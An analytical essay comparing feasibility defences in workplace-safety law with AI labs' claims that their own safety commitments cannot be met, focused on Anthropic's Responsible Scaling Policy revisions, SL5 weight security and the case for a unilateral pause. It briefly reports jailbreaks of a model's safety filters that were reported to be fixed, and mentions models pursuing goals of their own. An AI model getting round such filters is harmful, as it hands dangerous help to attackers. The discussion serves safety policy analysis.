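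The Coal Board lost after arguing that it would be far too expensive to prop up every road in every mine. Many roads were stable and needed no props, and the court was concerned with the one that had collapsed on Edwards. When Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, it kept the burden of proof on the defendant, who in a criminal case must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

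Suppose a factory could spend £500,000 on an extraction system that would prevent injuries valued at £200,000 on an agreed scale. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis says not to install it. Under *Edwards* the factory probably has to, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. If the system cost £20 million, a hundred times the benefit, the factory would probably be excused. Asquith gave no ratio, so there is a lot of room for argument between these two cases. Under the American cotton dust ruling, OSHA would need to know whether the system worked and whether the industry could pay for it and survive, but it would not compare the cost with the benefit.

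### What an employer has to prove

OSHA has the burden of proof when it makes a rule. If an employer is later cited for breaking the rule and argues that compliance was infeasible, the employer has to prove it.

The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears these disputes, explained the defence in *Seibel Modern Manufacturing & Welding Corporation* in 1991. Seibel made steel cases for industrial batteries. On large cases, one worker welded the metal while another held it in place without shaded lenses to protect his eyes from the arc. The company's president testified that the man holding the metal could not read his ruler through dark lenses. He also said that a jig, a device that clamps the pieces in position, could not replace the man because the cases came in about 5,000 sizes and the metal was often bent. The government's lawyer suggested that he meant a jig would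 be slow and expensive. "No," he replied. "I am saying it would be impossible."

The government pointed out that Seibel had never tried shaded lenses or jigs on this work. The company already used jigs for small cases ordered in quantity, and nobody had shown how many of the larger ones were too irregular for them. Seibel's own expert witness agreed that even a very light shade would be better than clear glass. The Commission thought the facts were close and sent the case back to a judge to decide.

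The Commission did settle the law. In its early years it had required employers to prove that compliance was impossible, and the government wanted it to return to that standard, citing the Supreme Court's definition of "feasible" as "capable of being done". The Commission refused to apply that definition literally. An employer doesn't have to install a safety measure that can be physically installed but can't protect anyone without unreasonably disrupting the work. But an employer can't rely on custom, and must change its work practices as far as is reasonably necessary. An employer who proves that the prescribed measure is infeasible must also prove either that it used another protection or that none was feasible.

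The burden of proof can decide a case. In 1986 Dun-Par, a construction contractor, persuaded the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) that guardrails would not stay up long enough on its building floors to protect anyone. The Commission then required the government to show that something else would have worked. An appeals court reversed this and put the burden on the contractor. When the case returned to the Commission, in *Dun-Par Engineered Form Co*, the defence failed because the company had not shown that safety nets and catch platforms were infeasible. One commissioner added that he had no view on whether they were feasible in general.

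Courts do not accept a bare assertion that compliance was impossible. In *E&R Erectors Inc v. Secretary of Labor* (1997), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, an employer had let ironworkers install steel columns beside an open edge more than 25 feet up without fall protection. It claimed that compliance was impossible, but its brief said only that the elements of the defence "were present", and its own vice-president had conceded that lifelines were feasible. His objection was that they were dangerous because workers could get tangled in them. That is a separate defence with its own requirements, which the company had not met either.

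OSHA's manual for its inspectors (2020) lists the facts to collect when an employer says that a guard on a table saw would interfere with the work. Inspectors should find out whether the guard would make the work impossible or only harder, and whether the employer could use it some of the time or for some jobs. They should also ask whether the employer has tried a guard or considered other ways to reduce the danger. The manual also covers partial compliance. If ventilation can't bring a toxic vapour below the legal limit, the employer must still install whatever ventilation is feasible, and then give workers respirators to cover the gap.

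### How the forecasts turned out

Supporters of regulation like to cite the example of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic. In early 1974 it emerged that workers exposed to the gas were dying of a rare liver cancer. OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 parts per million that April and a permanent limit of 1 part per million later that year. The old limit had been 500, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*. The project is not neutral, since it collects predictions of ruin that did not come true, but it quotes a typical industry claim that anything below 50 parts per million was "uneconomic". In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the rule and said OSHA could require improvements that the industry had not yet made.

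Manufacturers met the limit, partly by developing ways to clean their reactors without sending workers inside. *OSHA's 1974 vinyl chloride standard*, a case study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared the forecasts with what happened. The forecast is usually quoted as about $1 billion and actual spending as $228 million to $278 million, roughly a quarter of the forecast. In its wider review of OSHA's rules, the Office concluded that OSHA was weak at judging what new technology could do and gathered little systematic information on how its rules had worked out.

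*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecast and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast was too high for 12 of them and too low for 6. A revised version, published in 2000, covered 28 rules, with 14 forecasts too high and 3 too low. Both versions support the view that rules tend to cost less than forecast, but in both, many forecasts were about right or too low.

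The forecasts in these counts came from the government agencies that wrote the rules, so the counts are not evidence that industry exaggerates, though people often cite them that way. Harrington and colleagues considered industry's estimates only as a possible influence on the agencies. They mention one well-known industry estimate, that cutting sulphur dioxide would cost as much as $1,500 a ton. Permits to emit a ton later traded at about $150. But they did not test industry's forecasts systematically, and they remark that bias in those forecasts would be no surprise.

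Their explanation of the errors also makes the result less encouraging than it looks. Agencies often overestimated the total cost of a rule only because they overestimated how much it would achieve. Suppose an agency expects a rule to cut pollution by 100 tons at $1,000 a ton, for a total of $100,000. If firms cut only 60 tons at that price, the total is $60,000, even though the agency predicted the cost per ton correctly. For rules made by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency, Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of the cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. They were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let firms look for the cheapest method. Unforeseen innovation explains part of the overestimation, as does some agencies' practice of publishing the highest plausible cost instead of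 the most likely one.

These studies also cover only rules that governments adopted. OSHA had already dropped the limit of 100 micrograms for cotton dust because it thought the mills could not reach it. If OSHA was right, the limit really was infeasible, but no comparison of forecast and actual costs will include it. The record is a good reason to be sceptical of a large cost estimate for a rule that a regulator has examined and found feasible, but it is much weaker evidence about a demand that nobody has examined.

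### California's electric cars

Sometimes the obstacle is real. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 per cent of the seven largest carmakers' sales in the state by 1998, 5 per cent by 2001 and 10 per cent by 2003. At the time that meant battery-electric cars, and the carmakers objected that the batteries were not good enough.

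The carmakers could build an electric car, and General Motors began leasing one, the EV1, in late 1996. But the lead-acid batteries then available gave a short range, and carmakers could not meet a sales quota without buyers. The Board appointed a panel of battery experts rather than take the carmakers' word for this. The panel visited developers and reported in 1995 that better batteries would not be in commercial production in time for 1998. In March 1996 the Board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003 and kept the 10 per cent quota. In return, the carmakers agreed to demonstrate a limited number of cars with advanced batteries on the road, continue their research, and sell cleaner petrol cars across the country earlier than the law required.

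The Board later weakened the 2003 quota too, letting carmakers earn part of their credit with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. By 2023 about a fifth of new cars sold in California were battery-electric, so the carmakers would have been wrong to say that the quotas could never be met. It took an independent panel to establish that they were right about 1998, and even then the Board obtained something in exchange for the delay.

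### What carries over to AI labs

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or lending, to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The clause does not mention cost. If a provider can't eliminate a risk, it must still put mitigation and control measures in place where appropriate, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. This resembles the OSHA rule about ventilation and respirators. The Act doesn't define "technically feasible", but it requires providers to take account of the acknowledged state of the art. It has separate provisions for general-purpose models like the ones frontier labs train, so a critic can't simply cite Article 9 against a lab for training one.

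Most demands on AI labs have no such law behind them, and this affects the burden of proof. An American employer has to prove infeasibility because OSHA has already held hearings and shown, with evidence that a court can review, that the industry as a whole can comply. A critic who posts a demand on a forum hasn't shown this, so it would be unfair to make the lab disprove the critic's unsupported claim that the demand is feasible. The critic should first give some reason to think it can be done, such as an example of somebody doing it. After that, it is fair to expect the lab to explain what stands in the way, since it has the information. The lab has less to complain about if it wrote the requirement itself, because it presumably thought it could comply.

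Examples are harder to find in AI. OSHA could point to mills that already met its limit, and fans and filters were well understood. No AI company has shown that it can meet SL5, RAND's highest security level. A lab that says it can't reach SL5 this year may well be right, and nobody can refute it by pointing to a competitor. But the lack of an example doesn't prove impossibility, as vinyl chloride showed. The useful evidence is what the lab has tried and spent, and what its engineers say would have to change.

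Outsiders rarely see that evidence. An OSHA inspector can walk through a factory, photograph the saw and interview the person who uses it. Witnesses like Seibel's president and Hocutt had to answer an opponent's questions on the record. A lab can publish a claim that something is infeasible without answering any questions. Some of its reasons for secrecy are good, since a detailed account of its security weaknesses would help thieves. The cotton industry also had reasons for confidentiality, and as a result the court accepted OSHA's estimate over the industry's objections. A lab that can't publish its evidence can show it to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, as Anthropic did when it invited METR to review internal data.

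AI also changes faster than cotton mills did. OSHA gave the mills four years to comply, and neither the dust nor the machinery changed very much in that time, whereas a frontier lab replaces its models several times in four years. A claim of infeasibility that is true in January may be out of date by summer, so it needs a date and a plan for reviewing it, like the Board's decision to keep its target for 2003. Attackers also improve, so a level of security that was within reach last year may not stop them now.

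The "gross disproportion" test is the hardest to transfer, because it needs an estimate of the risk, and labs lack the long experience that mine owners had of rock falls. Suppose a precaution would cost a lab $1 billion, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. If the precaution lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it is worth $10 billion and the lab plainly has to take it. If it lowers the chance by a thousandth of a point, it is worth $10 million, and the cost is a hundred times the benefit. Informed people disagree about such probabilities by more than that. A lab can still follow Asquith's procedure by writing down its estimates of the risk and the precaution's cost before it decides, so that others can check whether it believed its own figures.

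Regulators could also bind a whole industry, which no critic of a single lab can do. OSHA's limits applied to every cotton mill in the country at once, so a mill that spent money on ventilation did not lose business to an American competitor that spent nothing. A lab that takes a precaution alone may bear costs that it would not bear if the law required the same precaution of every lab, and cost records from regulated industries do not include those costs.

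## Anthropic's claim that its own safety requirements could not be met

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it might be unable to meet some of the requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had set these requirements itself, and no regulator had imposed them. The last version before the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), publicly committed the company to holding back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

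Anthropic set capability thresholds for its models and matched each one to a set of safeguards. Once a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, the company had to apply its ASL-3 standards. These guard against misuse of the model and theft of its weights by criminals and other attackers without state backing. Once a model could fit about two years of AI progress into one, the company needed at least ASL-4 security, which would stop states from stealing the weights. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

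Anthropic also set out what it would do if the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready in time. It would first look for stopgaps that gave the same protection. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. It never wrote equivalent instructions for ASL-4, which it had not yet defined in detail, but its general commitment applied to every threshold. It described the safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

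Nine months later, Anthropic had changed its view. Announcing version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the stronger safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It illustrated the difficulty with a 2024 RAND report's description of SL5 as "currently not possible". It gave two other reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act, and governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also said it could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for not doing so, because a weak definition would probably have drawn less criticism than a rewrite.

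Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic then revised the policy four times in five months without changing that structure. The fourth revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
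|---|---|---|
| Stopping states from stealing the weights of a model that greatly speeds up AI research | Anthropic has to do this | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry, and plans research projects on how to do it |
| If the safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic holds the model back | Anthropic delays if it has a significant lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and it has yet to match them |
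| If a competitor goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain its reasoning in a risk report |

### What SL5 would take

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five security levels, each meant to stop a different kind of attacker. A lab at SL1 can keep out amateurs, and one at SL3 can cope with a criminal syndicate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers at SL5 as institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. A lab at SL5 therefore has to withstand techniques its own engineers may never have seen, which helps explain why RAND thought labs would probably need help from the national security community.

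Protecting model weights from the most capable states would severely disrupt a lab's daily work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the related problem of protecting a lab's knowledge of how to train models. To protect that knowledge from those states, a lab might need isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare. A lab protecting its weights from the same attackers would probably face similar restrictions.

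State-proof security would also require Anthropic to rethink how it sells its product. In a LessWrong discussion of the new policy, one commenter asked why such security was so hard if the US government already trusted Claude with classified information. Another replied that the government's servers were probably fairly secure, but that Anthropic also kept the weights in many internet-connected data centres to serve its other customers. This commenter guessed that giving up those data centres would cost the company 99 per cent of its income. The figure is rhetorical, but the point is sound, because an attacker needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the least protected.

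Several organisations have worked on the problem since 2024. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by a co-author of the RAND report, proposed a national effort to reach SL5. An SL5 Task Force published the first revision of a standard in May 2026. Lisa Thiergart, its head of research on the standard, presented it that July at a workshop run by NIST (2026), the American standards agency. NIST has also released draft guidance on securing AI data centres, as the law firm Wiley reported in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

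The most important change came in August 2026. RAND had called SL5 impossible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 data centre that its researchers said people could build "today with proven technologies". The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. But the facility is designed only for running finished models, and RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response. Training is harder to isolate because researchers keep changing the code and moving data in and out. Nobody has yet shown that a company can reach SL5 while developing new models at the pace of a frontier lab.

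Most labs seem to be far from SL5. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4, though labs don't publish this information. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's organisers write that on the present course SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. By then a lab would already have the models that most need protecting.

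### Karnofsky's case for achievable targets

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, published a long defence of it the day it came out, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing for himself rather than the company. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and he joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. One of his original aims was to put pressure on companies. He reasoned that a company that had announced a model was unsafe without certain protections would be embarrassed to fall short, and so would work hard to put them in place.

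Karnofsky now thinks this works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. By analogy, he says he would run five kilometres faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. His main example of success is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse. The company had to build filters into its products and keep them cheap to run. It also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get the other companies that sell access to Claude to use the same filters. Karnofsky believes busy people in many departments did this work because the policy made it a public goal. He isn't sure it was worth the effort.

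According to Karnofsky, preparations for ASL-4 lacked the urgency of the earlier work. Anthropic had based the ASL-4 requirements on what would make the risk low, without first asking what it could achieve. Staff could either pursue long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon.

He also thinks the targets distorted the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic declared a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Still, his account of the pressure is more credible because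 it is uncomfortable for an employee to admit.

The same pressure exists whenever a company measures something itself and would be harmed by a bad result. A target that was expensive but achievable would create it too, and a company can relieve it by letting someone else do the measuring. So Karnofsky has shown that the old arrangement was unhealthy, but not that easier targets were the only way to fix it.

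If a company bases its targets on what it can achieve, however, meeting them shows that it has worked hard but not that its models are safe. The cotton dust limit had the same weakness, though OSHA was open about it. Anthropic promises similar openness. It still recommends that the industry follow the standard it thinks would make the risk low, and it says its risk reports will describe the gap between that standard and its own practice. Whether this is an adequate substitute for meeting the standard depends on how candid Anthropic is in them.

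### Safeguards or a pause

Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the upper thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then "except by either pausing AI development (potentially for years)" or by giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar, for example by releasing models only in very limited settings.

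Karnofsky concedes here that Anthropic could have complied. The policy required the company either to have the safeguards ready or to hold the model back. It set no calendar date for ASL-4. The safeguards were due when a model crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had a good deal of control over when that happened because it decided what to train. A pause would have met the requirement immediately and given the security team more time to prepare the safeguards. They were out of reach only if Anthropic kept training at roughly its existing pace, and the policy didn't entitle it to do that.

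Anthropic, not a critic, wrote both halves of the requirement, including the pause. Its stated reason for the pause was that such a model would pose an unacceptable risk without the safeguards.

Karnofsky argues that a pause would have been a bad idea for Anthropic, not that it was impossible, mainly because he expects competitors to treat it as an opportunity. Anthropic gave a similar reason in the text of version 3.0, writing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused and others carried on. The announcement was less clear. Readers who saw that the safeguards might be "outright impossible" could easily have missed that the company had another way to comply and had decided against committing to it.

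### Was the old policy a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that state-proof security was out of reach. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he says he repeatedly told the company's staff this, online and at events, and they replied that Anthropic was on track to achieve such security and ready to pause if it didn't. Some told him he lacked the expertise to judge and should defer to Jason Clinton, one of the company's security leaders. Habryka predicted that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 requirements before it had to meet them, and he wrote "I told you so" after it did.

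The perfectionism charge does not fairly apply to Habryka, who had been telling Anthropic that its target was unrealistic. He objects that the company misled people about what it could do. He recalls people arguing that America had to build powerful AI before China. When he answered that China would steal the weights, they assumed it couldn't, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how hard preventing theft would be. Another commenter, who had discussed SL5 with funders and policy researchers, had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy, so it is unclear how many people the policy influenced.

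Habryka's other complaint is that Anthropic broke its word. He says that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He writes that in almost every conversation they described it as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to its thresholds.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it had always reserved the right to change the policy. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company. The change was not hasty either, since Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025, a year before it appeared.

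When METR introduced these policies in 2023, it also suggested what people now call an escape clause, which Karnofsky quotes. Under this clause, a developer could continue despite failing its own standard if it believed that the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

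Anthropic had put a looser form of this in a footnote to version 2.2. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

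But in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to decide whether this clause applied. Karnofsky considered waiting and says that waiting wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for the policy's official requirements and another for their actual work. He also expected that nobody would respond to the alarm, and that other companies would learn that they could drop such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

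The argument in the comments was mainly about an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had defended the policy. Habryka cited it as an example of staff presenting the policy as binding. Hubinger replied that he had been answering someone who claimed the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He wrote that the text did make this clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question. He added that he had always said the approach depended on governments turning such policies into regulation. He now thought that was extremely unlikely, so he believed it made sense for the company to rely on transparency instead.

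Habryka answered with an analogy in which a LessWrong user worries that the site will share private messages, and Habryka replies that the privacy policy clearly commits the site never to do so. A week later, he uses another clause to change the policy and sends the messages to strangers. Saying that he had only been describing the policy as it stood at the time would be a poor excuse.

Hubinger is right that clarity and permanence are different. But people who ask when a company will pause usually want to know what it will do, and an answer that doesn't mention that the company can change the rule is incomplete. Outsiders who study these policies also read the old one as a commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, states that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Karnofsky grants that people could easily think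 Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

The fairest description is that Anthropic made a real commitment, published a procedure for changing it, and followed that procedure, so it was entitled to make the change. People who had relied on what its staff told them still have a legitimate complaint. Habryka exempts Karnofsky from this complaint because he had found Karnofsky's comments clear and consistent over the years. In an earlier paper on commitments of this kind, Karnofsky suggested that companies reserve the right to abandon them if a less careful developer was close to building a more capable model.

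Karnofsky also makes an argument that philosophers would call actualist. He doesn't believe any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, so he thinks little is lost by admitting it. As with Professor Procrastinate, the argument works better as a guide for outsiders than as an excuse for Anthropic.

### ASL-3, the requirement that Anthropic met

Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is the best evidence that a lab can meet a demanding requirement of its own. It put the safeguards in place in May 2025 and, according to Anthropic, did so alone and at reasonable cost. It had expected the security part to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. But the strength of this evidence depends on what ASL-3 required, which Anthropic narrowed that same month.

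The ASL-3 security standard originally required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote. Yet the company defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the model weights, or who could request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore no longer had to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights.

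Anthropic argued that this protection was unnecessary. It said the danger at that level was that many people would use an unguarded model to make weapons, and that a jailbreak that worked on every question was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also said that only a few employees could have stolen the weights. Karnofsky gives a different reason. He writes that some people at Anthropic had believed the aim was to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had a less demanding standard in mind, and he thinks the company would probably have met it even without one of its main security projects, a limit on how quickly data can leave its systems.

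The protection could have been both unnecessary and unachievable, but the two reasons support different conclusions. If it was unnecessary, Anthropic lost nothing important by dropping it. If it was unachievable, then ASL-3 as some of the staff understood it was another target that the company couldn't reach in time. Karnofsky says that one reading of ASL-3 security was achievable but not very ambitious, while the other was ambitious but not reasonably achievable. Anthropic can fairly claim to have met the less ambitious standard.

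The protection against jailbreaks is a stronger example, though Habryka doubts that too. He guessed that anyone could get past any model's safeguards in about ten hours, which would barely delay someone serious about building a biological weapon. Other commenters pointed out that his example involved a nerve agent, and that Anthropic's new protections covered only biological weapons at the time. One of the people behind that jailbreak added that their group had later broken the biological protections too, after about 40 hours of work, and had reported the flaw so that it could be fixed. Habryka accepted that he might be wrong. Anthropic's standard allowed some breaches, as long as realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently and the company found and repaired weaknesses quickly. The commenters' evidence suggests that the protections made attacks harder, but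 it doesn't settle whether they met that standard.

### How much of the claim holds up

Anthropic is probably right that it can't reach SL5 within a couple of years while training frontier models at its current pace. Habryka, a critic of the new policy, agrees, and the SL5 Task Force expects the standard to arrive late. RAND's August design is a reason to review that judgement, especially for models that a lab has finished training. But Anthropic made its claim six months before the design appeared, and building such a facility would take time.

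SL5 may not be the right test, however. In the same version of the policy that it was defending, Anthropic recommended security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the most dangerous models it described, so it was quoting RAND on a higher level than the one it recommended. Anthropic could answer that the right level, as it wrote, depends on the strongest attackers who aren't part of a credible safety regime. A lab acting alone can't assume such a regime exists, so it might need to defend itself against every state, including the most capable. But the company hasn't explained this publicly, or published evidence that SL4 is out of reach. The best evidence for that is Karnofsky's own judgement that a lab couldn't stop states from stealing its weights in time without something like a pause.

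Besides security, the old policy required Anthropic to show that models capable of automating its research didn't pose an unacceptable risk by pursuing goals of their own. Karnofsky writes that researchers may come to understand this problem very well, perhaps with help from AI, or may have little better than an educated guess. On that evidence, the requirement isn't known to be impossible, but it may have been unwise to promise to meet it by the time such models arrived.

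Anthropic may also have caused part of the difficulty itself. RAND warned in 2024 that labs might need to start investing immediately, and Anthropic had said that success depended on investment and advance planning. Yet Karnofsky describes preparations for ASL-4 that lacked urgency, and the company did not report launching its "moonshot" research projects on security until April 2026. An earlier start might not have been enough. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by publishing, in general terms, what it had tried and spent before it concluded that the safeguards might be impossible.

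None of this makes a pause impossible. In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations and says it would "strongly consider pausing" in others. Its case for abandoning the old commitment therefore depends on whether pausing would do any good if other developers continued.

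## Is it pointless for one lab to slow down alone?

Associated Press reporters note in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time. So when a lab says it can't pause alone, it usually means that a lone pause would achieve nothing or do harm.

Anthropic argued this way in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy, in which the company predicted that after a lone pause "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the more careful companies could no longer do useful safety work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company hadn't felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

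The argument has three premises:

1. Rivals would carry on at about the same speed.
2. Whoever took the lead would be less careful than the lab that paused.
3. The lab that paused would lose its influence on research, industry standards and policy.

Even if all three are true, a pause is a mistake only if the harm they describe outweighs the danger that the pause removes.

Kaplan was explaining why Anthropic wouldn't promise to pause, which is different from saying that it should never pause. A company can refuse to commit in advance and still decide to pause when the time comes. Similarly, Karnofsky doubts that a policy requirement will make a frontier company slow down much, but its managers might slow down because they think it is right. Anthropic's current policy still includes two situations in which it would delay alone.

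In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition for slower development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no lab could afford to slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". But this concerns the cost to the lab, and a pause that lost a lab half its customers might still make the world safer.

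### What a pause removes and what it adds

Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe that a pause removes from the lab's own work, and *b* the risk that it adds by way of rivals. Then:

change in overall risk = b − a

The pause helps only if *a* is greater than *b*. If they are equal it is pointless, and if *b* is greater it backfires.

Suppose a lab is considering a one-year pause. Its chief executive and one of its critics agree that the pause would reduce the risk from the lab's own work by 2 percentage points, but that the risk would rise by 10 points if a less careful rival took the lead as a result. They disagree only about how likely the rival would be to take the lead.

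| | Chief executive | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed from the lab's own work (*a*) | 2 points | 2 points |
| Chance that the pause hands the lead to a less careful rival | 50% | 10% |
| Extra risk if that happens | 10 points | 10 points |
| Risk added through rivals (*b*) | 5 points | 1 point |
| Overall effect of the pause | Risk rises by 3 points | Risk falls by 1 point |

With these figures, the pause is worthwhile if the chance is below 20 per cent. Nobody can look up that chance, and the chief executive's company earns more if people believe it is high. Karpf (2026) complains of this conflict of interest in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarking that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers of AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The conflict is a good reason for the company to publish its estimate and reasoning instead of asserting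 that a pause would backfire, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, defended Anthropic with illustrative odds. He argued that if things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and only a 60 per cent chance when anyone else does, stopping alone is a bad choice. This assumes that Anthropic will get there first if it carries on. If it has a one in four chance of being first, carrying on gives a 65 per cent chance of a good outcome (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60), so stopping would lower the odds by 5 points instead of 20. If stopping also made the race less frantic and raised everyone else's odds from 60 to 66 per cent, it would be the better choice.

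Amodei (2026) gives some support to that last possibility in his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leading lab speeds up its rivals by competing with them, it should slow them down a little by stopping, and an estimate of *b* has to allow for that.

The size of *a* depends on what the lab does with the time. If its engineers only wait for the pause to end, the lab will face the same dangers a year later. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause on these grounds. He thinks the models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much by studying them. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes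 an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, *a* is much larger now than in 2023, which strengthens the case for a lone pause, whatever has happened to *b*.

### How much would rivals gain?

Rivals have kept working. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan roundup of reactions to Amodei's November essay, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. But Google had presumably trained most of them before it could have heard about the delay. The releases show that Google wasn't waiting for Anthropic, but not whether it gained anything from Anthropic's decision.

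The claim that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace is harder to accept as written, because the pace depends on whoever is in front. If Anthropic stopped, the most likely leaders would be OpenAI and Google, which also have safeguards, so the extra risk depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than they are. People who admire Anthropic will think it is much more careful. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", and someone who holds that view has less reason to fear another lab taking the lead.

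China matters more to Amodei's argument. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger, especially if the question is whether Chinese companies would push the frontier much further by themselves. Freedom Bunker cites a ranking on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A small gap on one ranking can still take a long time to close, so these claims don't flatly contradict each other. But they show how much estimates of *b* can differ, even before considering how careful the Chinese companies are.

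Amodei's own essays weaken the premise about influence. He says in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. And if existing models are a gold mine for safety researchers, a lab that stopped training larger ones would still have plenty to study. It would lose access to the newest models and, in time, revenue and probably staff. A lab that stayed out for years might well have little influence left, but it would lose that influence gradually.

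### Pausing to persuade others

A lab might pause partly to show rivals and governments that it takes the danger seriously. This reason should appeal to Anthropic, since the race to the top depends on companies copying each other's good practices. After Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

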